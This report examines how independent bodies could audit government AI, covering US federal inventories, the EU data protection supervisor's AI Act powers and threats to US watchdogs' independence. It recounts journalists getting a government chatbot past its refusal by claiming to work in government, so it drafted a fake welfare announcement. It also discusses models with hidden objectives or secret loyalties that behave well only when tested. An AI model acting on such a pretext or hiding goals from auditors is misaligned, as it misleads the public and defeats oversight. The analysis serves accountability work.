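# Independent Agencies That Audit Government AI for Bias and Manipulation: What They Could Detect and What They Would Miss

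## What an AI watchdog for government would look for, and what it can see

An AI watchdog for government is a public body that checks the artificial intelligence systems a government itself uses. A regulator of AI companies supervises what private firms build and sell, though the two roles overlap when a ministry rents software from such a firm. The systems a watchdog checks range from formulas that rank families or taxpayers by risk to chatbots that answer the public on the government's behalf. An inspector can find some faults in a table of past decisions, but others may never show up in the answers to any question the inspector thinks to ask.

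### Where governments use AI

Even a complete list of the systems to check is hard to get. Most US federal agencies must report their AI uses to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and the rest report on themselves. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in 2025, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of the same inventories, reports that uses grew by 69% in a year, while Global Government Forum reports 105%, because the two start from different totals for 2024. Agencies labelled 445 of the uses "high-impact", meaning that the output is the principal basis for a decision. Brookings found that the inventories lacked some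 of the required information on risk controls for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation.

The older systems mostly score people. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a machine-learning system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that combines administrative records into a risk score to help staff screen child-welfare cases. Newer systems produce text, and their use is growing. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 32 generative AI uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later. Some of these newer systems help officials with drafting and research. Austria's Federal Chancellery began to roll out one called GovGPT in July 2026, and *Minister Kneissl?*, a report in the tabloid Krone, lists its errors, including the names of the chancellor and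 the justice minister. Others answer the public directly, including the chatbot on America.gov, which the US government launched on 29 September 2026, and RSA Facts, a South African pilot meant to help citizens recognise misinformation.

With an AI agent, a person sets the goal and the limits, and the system plans the steps and carries them out through other software. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes this as a move from tools that answer questions to systems that act. *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Japan's Digital Agency is opening an agent service to about 180,000 officials. The agency also plans a more powerful tool that can run tens to hundreds of steps in a row, opening files, executing commands and reading websites. An agent may already have acted on a mistake that an official could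 have caught in a chatbot's text.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Most of the newer systems use language models. A language model is a program that takes text, computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model, first on an enormous body of writing and then on examples and ratings of good answers. The operator, such as a ministry, adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that users usually do not see. Adding one line to the system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour within minutes, without changing the weights.

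A chatbot can give different answers to the same question for several reasons. It picks words partly by chance. Its operator may have edited the system prompt or switched to a new model. If it searches official websites before answering, its answers will change as those sites change. Earlier messages in the conversation also affect the answer. When journalists asked the chatbot RSA Facts for an official-looking statement announcing a false increase in a welfare grant, it refused. After they typed that they worked inside government, it wrote the full statement, with the welfare agency's real telephone number at the bottom.

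America.gov shows how little an outsider can learn about why a chatbot's answers changed. On launch day its chatbot said that federal assessments of the 2020 election had found no fraud large enough to alter the outcome. A day later it refused to comment on past elections when asked the same question, though it still contradicted the president's claim about record inflation, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Accounts of the timing differ. TheWrap's *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, relaying the Associated Press, places the first refusals during the launch event, and Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported on 30 September that some users got answers and others refusals. The headline of Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) attributes the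 change to the White House, but The Straits Times called it unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. An edited system prompt would explain the refusals, and so might a filter on incoming questions or a switch between the two commercial models whose technology the site uses, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Dated copies of the settings would probably identify the cause, which further questions to the chatbot could not do.

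### What could be wrong, and what would prove it

*Group bias* is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, such as men and women. Suppose a child-welfare score comes out higher for families of one ethnic group than for other families with similar records. No single file would reveal this, since any one family's score may have a good explanation. The auditor has to compare averages, which requires a large number of decisions with the group recorded for each. People disagree about which averages should match, and there are rival fairness formulas. The auditor can often detect a gap in the system's outputs without seeing the model's inner workings.

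*Political slant* is a systematic difference in how a system treats political positions, parties or states. To find it, an auditor asks questions that differ only in the name of the party, repeating each one many times in fresh conversations. Shortly before South Africa's local elections of 4 November 2026, journalists tried a small version of this on RSA Facts, a chatbot run by the government's own communications service. According to allAfrica's *Government's New Anti-Misinformation Chatbot Generates Misinformation*, they demanded a yes or no on whether the ANC government was corrupt, and the bot answered "Yes" in all three conversations. It answered "No" for three rival parties and for President Cyril Ramaphosa, who leads the ANC. Three tries are too few to measure a slant, and forcing a yes or no exaggerates any lean. But the government's own bot answered against the governing party,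 so a slanted answer is poor evidence that anyone ordered the slant.

*Manipulation* is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that works by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. A benefits chatbot would manipulate claimants if it steered them away from appeals by falsely warning that an appeal stops their payments. Persuasion by accurate argument is not manipulation, even when it is effective. Wrong answers are not always manipulation either. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reported that errors by the US tax agency's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns. Such errors are harmful, but scattered mistakes do not push taxpayers in any particular direction. Transcripts alone cannot establish manipulation, because they record only what the system wrote. The auditor must also find out how the text affected readers, for example by comparing the choices of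 people who used the chatbot with those of similar people who did not.

A *hidden objective* is a goal that a model acquired in training and does not disclose. If the goal serves a particular person or organisation, it is a *secret loyalty*. For example, a drafting assistant in a procurement office might favour a certain supplier, but only in memos about large contracts. Thousands of ordinary test questions could fail to reveal this. Detection is harder still if the model has *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, because it may then behave well during the inspection and differently afterwards. The auditor therefore has reason to examine the training data and the inside of the model itself.

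### What an auditor may receive

An auditor with *black-box access* can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *White-box access* adds the model's weights and its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and adds a category of "outside-the-box" material, such as the model's training data.

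Contracts, impact assessments and test reports record what the designers told the system to optimise. Santoro argues that the decisive judgements are made in those instructions, because a system can produce unequal results while working exactly as designed, and officials who review its outputs see the effects but not the causes. He therefore considers audits too late and wants limits written into procurement. His extended example is an invented city. His argument applies to an agency that receives only outputs, but it is weaker against one that reads the design documents before a ministry buys anything.

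Logs record what real users asked and how the system responded, which invented test questions cannot reproduce. For an agent, logs may be the only way to reconstruct a sequence of actions, and the standard that accompanies Japan's agent service requires developers to keep audit trails. Dated copies of the system prompt show what the operator instructed and when. Training data can explain where a bias came from. If a developer will not hand the data over, *Auditing AI*, an essay on auditors' access, proposes that the law require disclosure of its balance across demographic groups and the origin of each sample. With the weights, an auditor can run the model out of the developer's sight, study its activations, or retrain it to see whether its safeguards hold. Much of this depends on decisions a ministry makes long before an audit, such as whether to keep logs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses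 "auditability" to mean the features of a system that make its data, decisions and processes available and traceable.

The auditor also has to watch for *falsified audit evidence*, meaning outputs or records that the audited party altered before the auditor saw them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulates one form of it, in which a developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The paper calls this "manipulation", but the term there has nothing to do with influence on the public. Its experiments suggest that inside access matters most for exposing such falsification and for detecting lies, whereas an audit for group bias gains more from extra queries and computing power.

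Companies resist deeper access because they say it exposes trade secrets and personal data. This objection matters in government because so much of the software comes from outside suppliers. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed US federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the system's origin. A legal right to inspect a ministry may let auditors see the system prompt and logs but not the model's weights, which the supplier holds.

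### Audits and monitoring

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning. Laws that use the word may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous review by an independent body with access to the data. In its useful sense, an *audit* is a systematic test of an AI system against a stated standard at one point in time. *Monitoring* is repeated or continuous observation of a system in use. Diakopoulos counts both as auditing, but they detect different problems.

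An audit of America.gov early on its launch day could have recorded accurate answers about the 2020 election, and an audit the next day could have recorded refusals. Each result would have been correct only for the version tested. Commercial chatbots shift in the same way. The political scientist Aengus Bridgman told Canadian MPs that during Quebec's 2026 election campaign ChatGPT recommended a party one day and stopped doing so the next, according to Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*. Only repeated questioning reveals such a change. But monitoring of this kind starts after the public is already exposed, and it may take years to encounter a rare but dangerous situation that an audit before launch could stage.

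### The two errors of a detector

Any test that sorts cases into harmful and harmless can miss a harmful case or wrongly flag a harmless one. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the test wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which the detector flags a case. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of harmful cases missed but increases the number of harmless cases flagged.

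When a fault is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if the detector is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are manipulative, and a detector catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It will also flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless answers, so staff must read 585 answers to find the 90 manipulative ones, and about 85% of the alarms are false. Researchers often summarise a detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not depend on how common the fault is, so an agency cannot use it alone to work out how many false alarms its staff will face.

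### Choices in building an agency

A legislature that sets up an AI watchdog has to settle its mandate, access, independence, staff and powers. The mandate determines which systems the watchdog can examine. Brookings compared federal AI inventories from two years and found 32 uses that were no longer classed as sensitive, including nine law-enforcement tools at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. If a watchdog's mandate depends on how agencies label their own systems, the agencies decide what it inspects.

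An agency's independence depends on who appoints its head, who funds its work and who can dismiss its staff. Diakopoulos suggests calling a check by the team that built the product an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit. Skilled staff are also scarce. Brookings found that little more than 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the US government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. Recruitment can narrow the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between a system and the people or models that check it, but only while people with the necessary ability exist.

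What happens after a finding depends on the agency's powers. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommends that the law require disclosure of the key components of audit findings, along with standard procedures for reporting harm. An agency that can only publish its findings depends on ministers, courts or the press to act on them. If it can also order a ministry to switch off a system, it can act on its own, but a false alarm from its detector may then interrupt a service people rely on.

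## The European Data Protection Supervisor: one body for the AI of the EU's institutions

The European Union has already given one body, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), most of these powers over its own administration. The EDPS has spent two decades checking how EU institutions handle personal data. In 2024, Article 74(9) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also made it the *market surveillance authority* for the AI systems that EU institutions, bodies and agencies put into service or use. There are about 80 of these organisations, including the European Commission, the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex. The only exception is the Court of Justice when it acts as a court.

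The term comes from product safety law, on which the AI Act builds. A *notified body* tests and certifies certain products before they go into use, and a market surveillance authority checks products afterwards. The EDPS does both for the EU institutions' own AI. According to its plan for 2026 and 2027, *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, it certifies only remote biometric identification (such as recognising faces in a crowd), systems that sort people by their bodily features, and emotion recognition. Even for these systems, an institution can sometimes choose an internal check instead.

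The Act classes many other uses as *high-risk*, including software that ranks job applicants or helps assess asylum claims. The provider (whoever developed the system or had it developed) assesses most of these systems itself, so the EDPS may first see such a system after it is already in use.

### From a request for documents to a fine

The EDPS can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone may file. It can then demand documents and data, enter premises and inspect without notice. For a high-risk system, Article 74 also gives it full access to the technical documentation and the training and testing data, remotely if necessary. It can also evaluate the system itself. Under Article 77, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU administration, can ask the EDPS to arrange a technical test if the documents do not show whether a high-risk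 system has violated fundamental rights.

The EDPS can request source code only as a last resort. It must give reasons for its request and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests it can run with data and documents, or found them insufficient. Most of a language model's behaviour comes from its weights, but Article 74 contains no reference to them. Under the Act's annex on certification, a notified body may ask for the trained model and its parameters once other means have failed. The Act's text therefore gives the EDPS a clearer right to white-box access when it certifies a face-recognition system than when it investigates a chatbot.

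If the EDPS finds a breach, it can order the institution to correct or withdraw the system within at most 15 working days. If the institution does nothing, the EDPS can restrict or prohibit the system. Article 100 also allows fines of up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches. A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the EDPS must hear the institution and consider its budget, and the fine must not impair the institution's work. The money goes into the EU's general budget, which finances most of the institutions, so a fine costs the EU as a whole nothing. An order to stop using a system is therefore probably the stronger sanction.

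### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The *2025 Annual Activity Report* (2026) of the EDPS dates the body's enforcement powers from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before those powers began, and postponed many of the rules the EDPS was preparing to enforce. Its preamble says the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

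| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5, including the ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Most other rules, including inspection powers and the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as policing, migration and hiring | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
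| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The delay also weakens powers that are formally in force. Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. The EDPS can ask for source code only to check requirements that do not become binding until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, its special right to training data has little to apply to, and it has no binding requirements to certify against.

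Some systems will be exempt for longer. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Omnibus also clarified the grace period for systems already in use. If one unit of a high-risk system is lawfully in service before the deadline, further units of the same model are exempt from the new duties as long as the design stays the same. This gives institutions a reason to start using a system before the deadline. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also gave the AI components of the EU's large border and police databases until the end of 2030 to comply.

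One change in the Omnibus helps audits for group bias, which often need data on ethnicity that EU privacy law restricts. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to the organisations that use those systems, and to the providers and users of other AI, where bias is likely to harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not require anyone to look for bias. Those who use the exception must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. They may not let other parties see it, which could exclude independent researchers, though the EDPS can rely on its own powers of access.

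On 25 August 2026, the EDPS web page on its AI Act role explained how to complain but mentioned no investigation, order or fine. The EDPS's enforcement powers were then about three weeks old. The bans had applied for eighteen months, but the EDPS had pursued them by letter. Its head, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, described this to a European Parliament working group as a "soft approach to enforcement". According to Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, the EDPS asked the institutions before February 2025 to check their own systems for banned practices, stop any they found and report back. No institution reported any banned practices.

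### Counting the systems

The EDPS again relied on the institutions' own reports when it drew up an inventory of their AI in 2025. It worked through the AI Act Correspondents, a network of legal, technical and policy staff appointed by the institutions. EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions* describes the exercise as voluntary and as one of the first by any market surveillance authority under the Act. The EDPS's plan gives the total as "more than one hundred" systems in use or under development, while its activity report gives around 186 in use or planned. The larger figure may include projects at an earlier stage.

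The high-risk uses clustered in employment and recruitment and in what the EU calls freedom, security and justice, which covers policing, borders and asylum. Generative AI was the most common technology overall, but the EDPS (2025) found that other types of machine learning dominated among the potentially high-risk systems. Systems that score or classify may therefore do much of the most sensitive work, and their outputs alone can often reveal group bias.

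The institutions mostly used tools made by others, largely off-the-shelf ones. The EDPS insists that an institution remains accountable for a system it has bought, but the institution may be unable to explain a fault in a model it has never been able to inspect.

A voluntary inventory misses any institution that does not answer. It can also miss a chatbot that staff use on their own initiative, or an AI feature added in an update to office software. These gaps are hard to estimate from the inside, but a public register that lists each system, such as the Dutch government's, at least lets outsiders look for them.

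Institutions could also misclassify their systems. Under Article 6(3), a system in a sensitive field is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or reliability. The institutions reported little profiling, but if some of them failed to recognise it in their own software, they could wrongly treat a high-risk system as exempt. US agencies have similar room for judgement when they decide whether an output is the "principal basis" for a decision. As a safeguard, the EU rule requires a provider that relies on the exemption to document its reasoning, which the authority can ask to see.

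The inventory also goes out of date quickly. In later conversations with the institutions, the EDPS learned that they were exploring AI agents, which it expects to arrive soon. Even an incomplete inventory is useful, though, because it helps the EDPS decide where to inspect first.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans manipulative AI whether or not the system is high-risk. It is the rule closest to the manipulation that a government watchdog would look for. To apply it to an institution's chatbot, the EDPS would have to establish each of the following:

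1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort materially how a person or group behaves.
3. The distortion works by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

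Suppose an EU agency's recruitment chatbot falsely tells rejected applicants that a complaint would bar them from future competitions, and few of them complain. The logs would prove that the statement was false, but it would be harder to prove that the deception was purposeful. An instruction in the system prompt to discourage complaints would be strong evidence. Without one, the agency will call the warning a mistake. According to the Act's preamble, nobody need have intended significant harm. But lawyers could still argue over whether "purposefully" covers behaviour that the model learned in training and that no person chose.

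The effect on applicants is even harder to prove, because it depends on what they would have done without the warning. Comparing them with applicants who did not use the chatbot could mislead, since people who ask a chatbot about complaints were probably already more inclined to complain. A randomised persuasion trial would avoid this problem, but no agency could ethically give false warnings to real applicants. The agency could also argue that applicants could still make an informed decision because its website stated the correct rule.

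An order in the system prompt would help here too, since the second condition can be met by an objective instead of an effect. It might not be enough, because the fourth condition still refers to a decision that people would not otherwise have taken. A court would have to settle whether an intended decision counts if nobody can show that anyone took it.

Applicants with a strong case lost a real chance of a job, while those with a hopeless one lost very little. Because harm need only be "reasonably likely", the EDPS does not have to wait for it to occur, and it can point to harm to a group. But when a small push affects many people, the EDPS may still be unable to find one person whose harm is plainly significant.

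The list also explains why the institutions' report of no banned practices in 2025 is weak evidence. An institution that had never measured its chatbot's effect on users could honestly report that it knew of no manipulation. The EDPS also has a gap in its evidence, because the ban covers every AI system but the Act's special rights of access to training data and source code cover only high-risk ones. A chatbot that answers general questions will often not count as high-risk, so the EDPS would have to rely on its general power to demand documents and data.

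Article 5 would not cover several other faults. A political slant that works by emphasis, without deception, does not meet the first condition. A secret loyalty is not an offence in itself. Group bias in high-risk systems falls under the postponed rules on data quality, although discrimination and data protection law already applies. In its older role, the EDPS enforces the EU institutions' data protection rules, and this may be its quickest way to act against a biased system that processes personal data.

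### Certifying and policing the same systems

A notified body must be independent of the provider and the operator of the system it assesses (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The EDPS can meet this test because it is separate from the agencies whose systems it would certify, but its roles as certifier and enforcer can conflict. If the EDPS certified a face-recognition system for Frontex and later found that it often misidentified travellers from one ethnic group, ordering the system's withdrawal would expose the EDPS's own mistake.

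Advising the institutions it supervises creates a similar conflict for the EDPS. It has launched a pilot for a *regulatory sandbox*, a controlled setting in which institutions develop and test AI under its guidance before using it. An institution that followed the guidance could reasonably object if the EDPS later fined it. The EDPS is also an EU body that must comply with the Act, so it supervises its own AI.

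The EDPS acknowledges that the double role "poses additional challenges". It plans functional separation between certification and market surveillance "when required", with rules on what information may pass between them and an appeals procedure. Its AI Unit is already separate from its data protection staff, and Wiewiórowski told the working group that he was considering new rules of procedure for cooperation between the two. These measures can stop an official from reviewing their own certificate, but the certification and surveillance teams would still answer to one Supervisor, whose reputation suffers if a certified system fails. A separate certifier would solve this, but it would compete for the same few experts. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027, so the EDPS has time to put the separation in place first.

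The EDPS's independence from the institutions is stronger than its internal separation. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, jointly appoint the Supervisor for five years from a list that the Commission draws up. Only the Court of Justice can dismiss the Supervisor. All four bodies use AI that the EDPS supervises, and Parliament and the Council also set its budget. Wiewiórowski credited some of the AI Unit's new recruits to Parliament's help in the budget negotiations. The selection of the next Supervisor was unfinished at the end of 2025.

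The best evidence that the EDPS will confront a powerful institution comes from its data protection work. It investigated the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 and ordered changes, and the Commission changed how it used the software. The EDPS closed the case in 2025 and reports that the Commission also revised its contract terms with Microsoft, which other EU bodies can use. An order in an AI case might also change a supplier's terms for other EU bodies, provided that the supplier wants to keep the contract.

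### Ten posts, and an AI Office inside the Commission

The EDPS (2025) reported in slides from April 2025 that its AI Unit had seven posts in that year's budget and three redeployed staff. That is about one person for every 19 of the 186 systems counted later, and the unit includes lawyers and policy specialists as well as engineers. The unit may have grown since, but in March 2026 Wiewiórowski was still asking whether the EDPS could run a proper sandbox "with its current technical and human capabilities". The EDPS planned to work on procedures for AI audits and criteria for inspections in 2026 and 2027, so it would still be developing them when it was due to receive its powers.

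Complaints could absorb much of this capacity. The EDPS received 133 admissible data protection complaints in 2025 and concluded 79, and 180 were open at the end of the year. Inadmissible complaints rose from 555 to 2,725, which the EDPS attributes partly to AI tools that send people to it regardless of jurisdiction. Its staff must still read and answer each one. The AI Act has opened a second channel for complaints.

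The EDPS calls adequate resources a "prerequisite" for its supervision. Its own remedies are to concentrate on the riskiest uses, train the institutions through the network of correspondents, and have some staff follow AI research and look for auditing tools. Training is a sensible use of ten people where institutions make honest mistakes, but it offers little protection against an institution that conceals something.

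The AI Office, part of the Commission, has more technical staff than the EDPS. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, although they cover models sold across the whole EU. The Omnibus entitles the AI Office to adequate resources but leaves the amount to the budget procedure. It also gives the Office exclusive authority over many products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (one that can serve many different tasks). That could have removed some of the institutions' chatbots from the EDPS's remit, but under the regulation's preamble, AI used by EU institutions stays with the EDPS.

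If the Commission runs an assistant on a commercial language model, the EDPS supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the model. If the EDPS is investigating a high-risk system and can't get information about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. In a case against the Commission, the EDPS would still make the final decision on the assistant, but it might need the AI Office, itself part of the Commission, to select and supply the most important evidence. The EDPS says its independence extends to the Commission's own AI systems, and it promises regular coordination with the AI Office.

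The EDPS describes "hybrid" cases in which national authorities supply the inputs and an EU body runs the system, and it says these cases need legal clarification. For example, if biased police records from one country distorted a score that an EU agency calculates, the EDPS could inspect the calculation, but responsibility for checking the records might fall to a national authority.

### Defence and national security

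Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A system used for both national security and ordinary border checks therefore remains within the Act. Policing does not count as national security, so Europol and Frontex have no general exemption. Only legislators can change the Act's scope, so the EDPS cannot close this gap itself.

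The exclusion probably exempts relatively little of the EU's own administration from oversight, because national security is mainly the member states' responsibility. A national government that copied the model would exempt far more. Its watchdog could inspect the benefits office's chatbot but not a system the intelligence service uses to brief ministers, where a slanted or manipulative answer could do more damage and fewer people could notice it. The watchdog might also have to take a ministry's word that a system serves only national security, because checking the claim would require access that the exclusion denies.

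## Independence in practice: the US privacy board and inspectors general

The United States has several watchdogs with legal access to the kind of secret programme that the European Data Protection Supervisor cannot inspect. Congress did not design them to check AI, but events since January 2025 show how well their legal protections work when a president wants to remove a watchdog's members. One of them, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, checks that counterterrorism work respects privacy and civil liberties. Congress created it on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks.

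### A board that can read secrets but cannot stop a programme

The president appoints the board's five members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board needs a quorum of three to act. It may see classified records from any executive agency, except those on covert action. It can advise the president and Congress, but it cannot order an agency to change or end a programme.

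Suppose an intelligence agency used a language model to summarise intercepted messages, and the summaries exaggerated the threat from one religious group. The board, unlike outside researchers, could read the system prompt and the logs. It could report the problem to Congress and publish whatever the classification rules allowed, but the agency could keep using the model.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members of the privacy board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and asked them to resign within two days. When they did not, the White House dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). It also removed the third Democrat, and *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that this left one active member. EPIC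 (2025), a privacy group, objected that the administration had given no grounds for the firings and that the board could not work without a quorum. The White House had disabled the board without changing its budget or its legal right to see secret information.

### A lawsuit over a missing sentence

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and on 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled their removal unlawful and ordered their reinstatement. Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned* quotes his view that the public has a substantial interest in oversight informed by "independent, candid, and expert advice".

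An appeals court suspended his order six weeks later. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) rests mainly on the wording of the board's statute, which does not restrict the removal of members. Courts have occasionally inferred such a restriction, but only for bodies that judge cases, and this board analyses and advises. The two members also argued that their removal would leave the board without a quorum. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had let other removals stand despite similar arguments.

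The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a larger case, Trump v. Slaughter, and reached a D.C. Circuit panel on 17 November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the members' lawyer pointed to changes in the statute. Congress had moved the board out of the president's own office and deleted a clause under which members served at the president's pleasure. The Justice Department argues that Congress never gave the members clear protection from removal. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) quotes its brief as calling the opposite reading "particularly implausible". Explicit protection in the statute would have spared the board this dispute, though that protection might not have survived the Slaughter ruling.

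The board's staff kept working and in April 2026 published a report on Section 702, the law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, including their exchanges with Americans. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the staff's report makes a strong case for renewing the law. FBI searches for Americans' data had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and compliance with the newest rules was 98.5%. The staff also described an FBI filtering tool whose use the bureau now records and restricts.

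On 17 March, the secret court that supervises this surveillance signed a ruling on search filters. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays press reports that the filters let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires, and that the court ordered changes. The government had still not released the ruling in late October, six weeks after the legal deadline, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board's staff missed a fault in the filters or described its repair. Unlike the court, even a board with all its members could not have ordered the changes.

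### Inspectors general: notice without protection

An inspector general heads an office inside a single department that audits the department's programmes and investigates misconduct. In late January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them. Federal law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and he did not give the notice. Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that the dismissals broke the law but declined to reinstate them, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. The notice rule gives Congress time to object, but a president can still dismiss an inspector general if Congress does nothing.

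An inspector general's office has a permanent staff and can keep working after its head leaves. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's searches in October 2025 and, according to International Business Times UK, put compliance at 98.6%, close to the figure the privacy board's staff later reported. The inspector general also found the FBI's internal auditing office short of staff and declined to conclude that the bureau's problems were "entirely in the past". An AI auditor that finds a high compliance rate should likewise examine the staff responsible for maintaining it.

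### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its founding statute let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three and struck down the restriction. It also overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 decision that independent agencies had relied on.

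Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for Congress, explains the reasoning. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses part of it. The FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. The same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such history. In October 2026 the Court declined to hear a dismissed labour board member's case, which Proskauer's *End Of The Line* (2026) takes as a sign that the Court sees little reason to revisit the question.

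According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the Court left room for protection where an agency "exercises no part of the executive power". The Court did not fully define that power, but said an agency exercises it when carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties.

An AI watchdog that only tested government chatbots and published the results would have the best claim to this exception. If it could also order a department to shut down a chatbot, it would be directing part of the executive branch, and a court would probably call that executive power. If it could compel a supplier to hand over a model's weights, it would be acting against a private party. A US watchdog may therefore have to choose between strong powers and a protected head. The privacy board only analyses and advises, so its case could show how far the exception extends.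 But if the D.C. Circuit decides the case on the missing sentence alone, the constitutional question will stay open.

The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit presidential influence, including quorum rules and votes that need more than a simple majority. On a party-balanced board, such a vote would need support from at least one member outside the president's party. But a president who can dismiss members at will can also use these rules to stop a board's work, as happened to the privacy board. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting staff finish audits and publish the results while seats are empty.

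The ruling also matters in Europe, because an agreement that allows companies to send personal data to the United States relies on the FTC and the privacy board as independent supervisors. The European Data Protection Board, the EU's joint body of privacy regulators, has asked the European Commission to examine the consequences, according to *Trump V. Slaughter* (2026), a note by the Swedish law firm Advokatfirman Delphi. The agreement remains valid for now.

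### An auditor that answers to Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) belongs to the legislative branch, so its head does not answer to the president as an FTC commissioner does. Congress can remove GAO's head, however, and the Supreme Court held in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. GAO can audit a department's AI and recommend changes, but Congress could not give it the power to switch a system off.

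| | Privacy board | Inspectors general at large departments | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent, after a congressional commission proposes names; one 15-year term |
| Removal | In dispute; the statute is silent | President, after notice and reasons to Congress | Congress, by impeachment or by joint resolution for stated causes |
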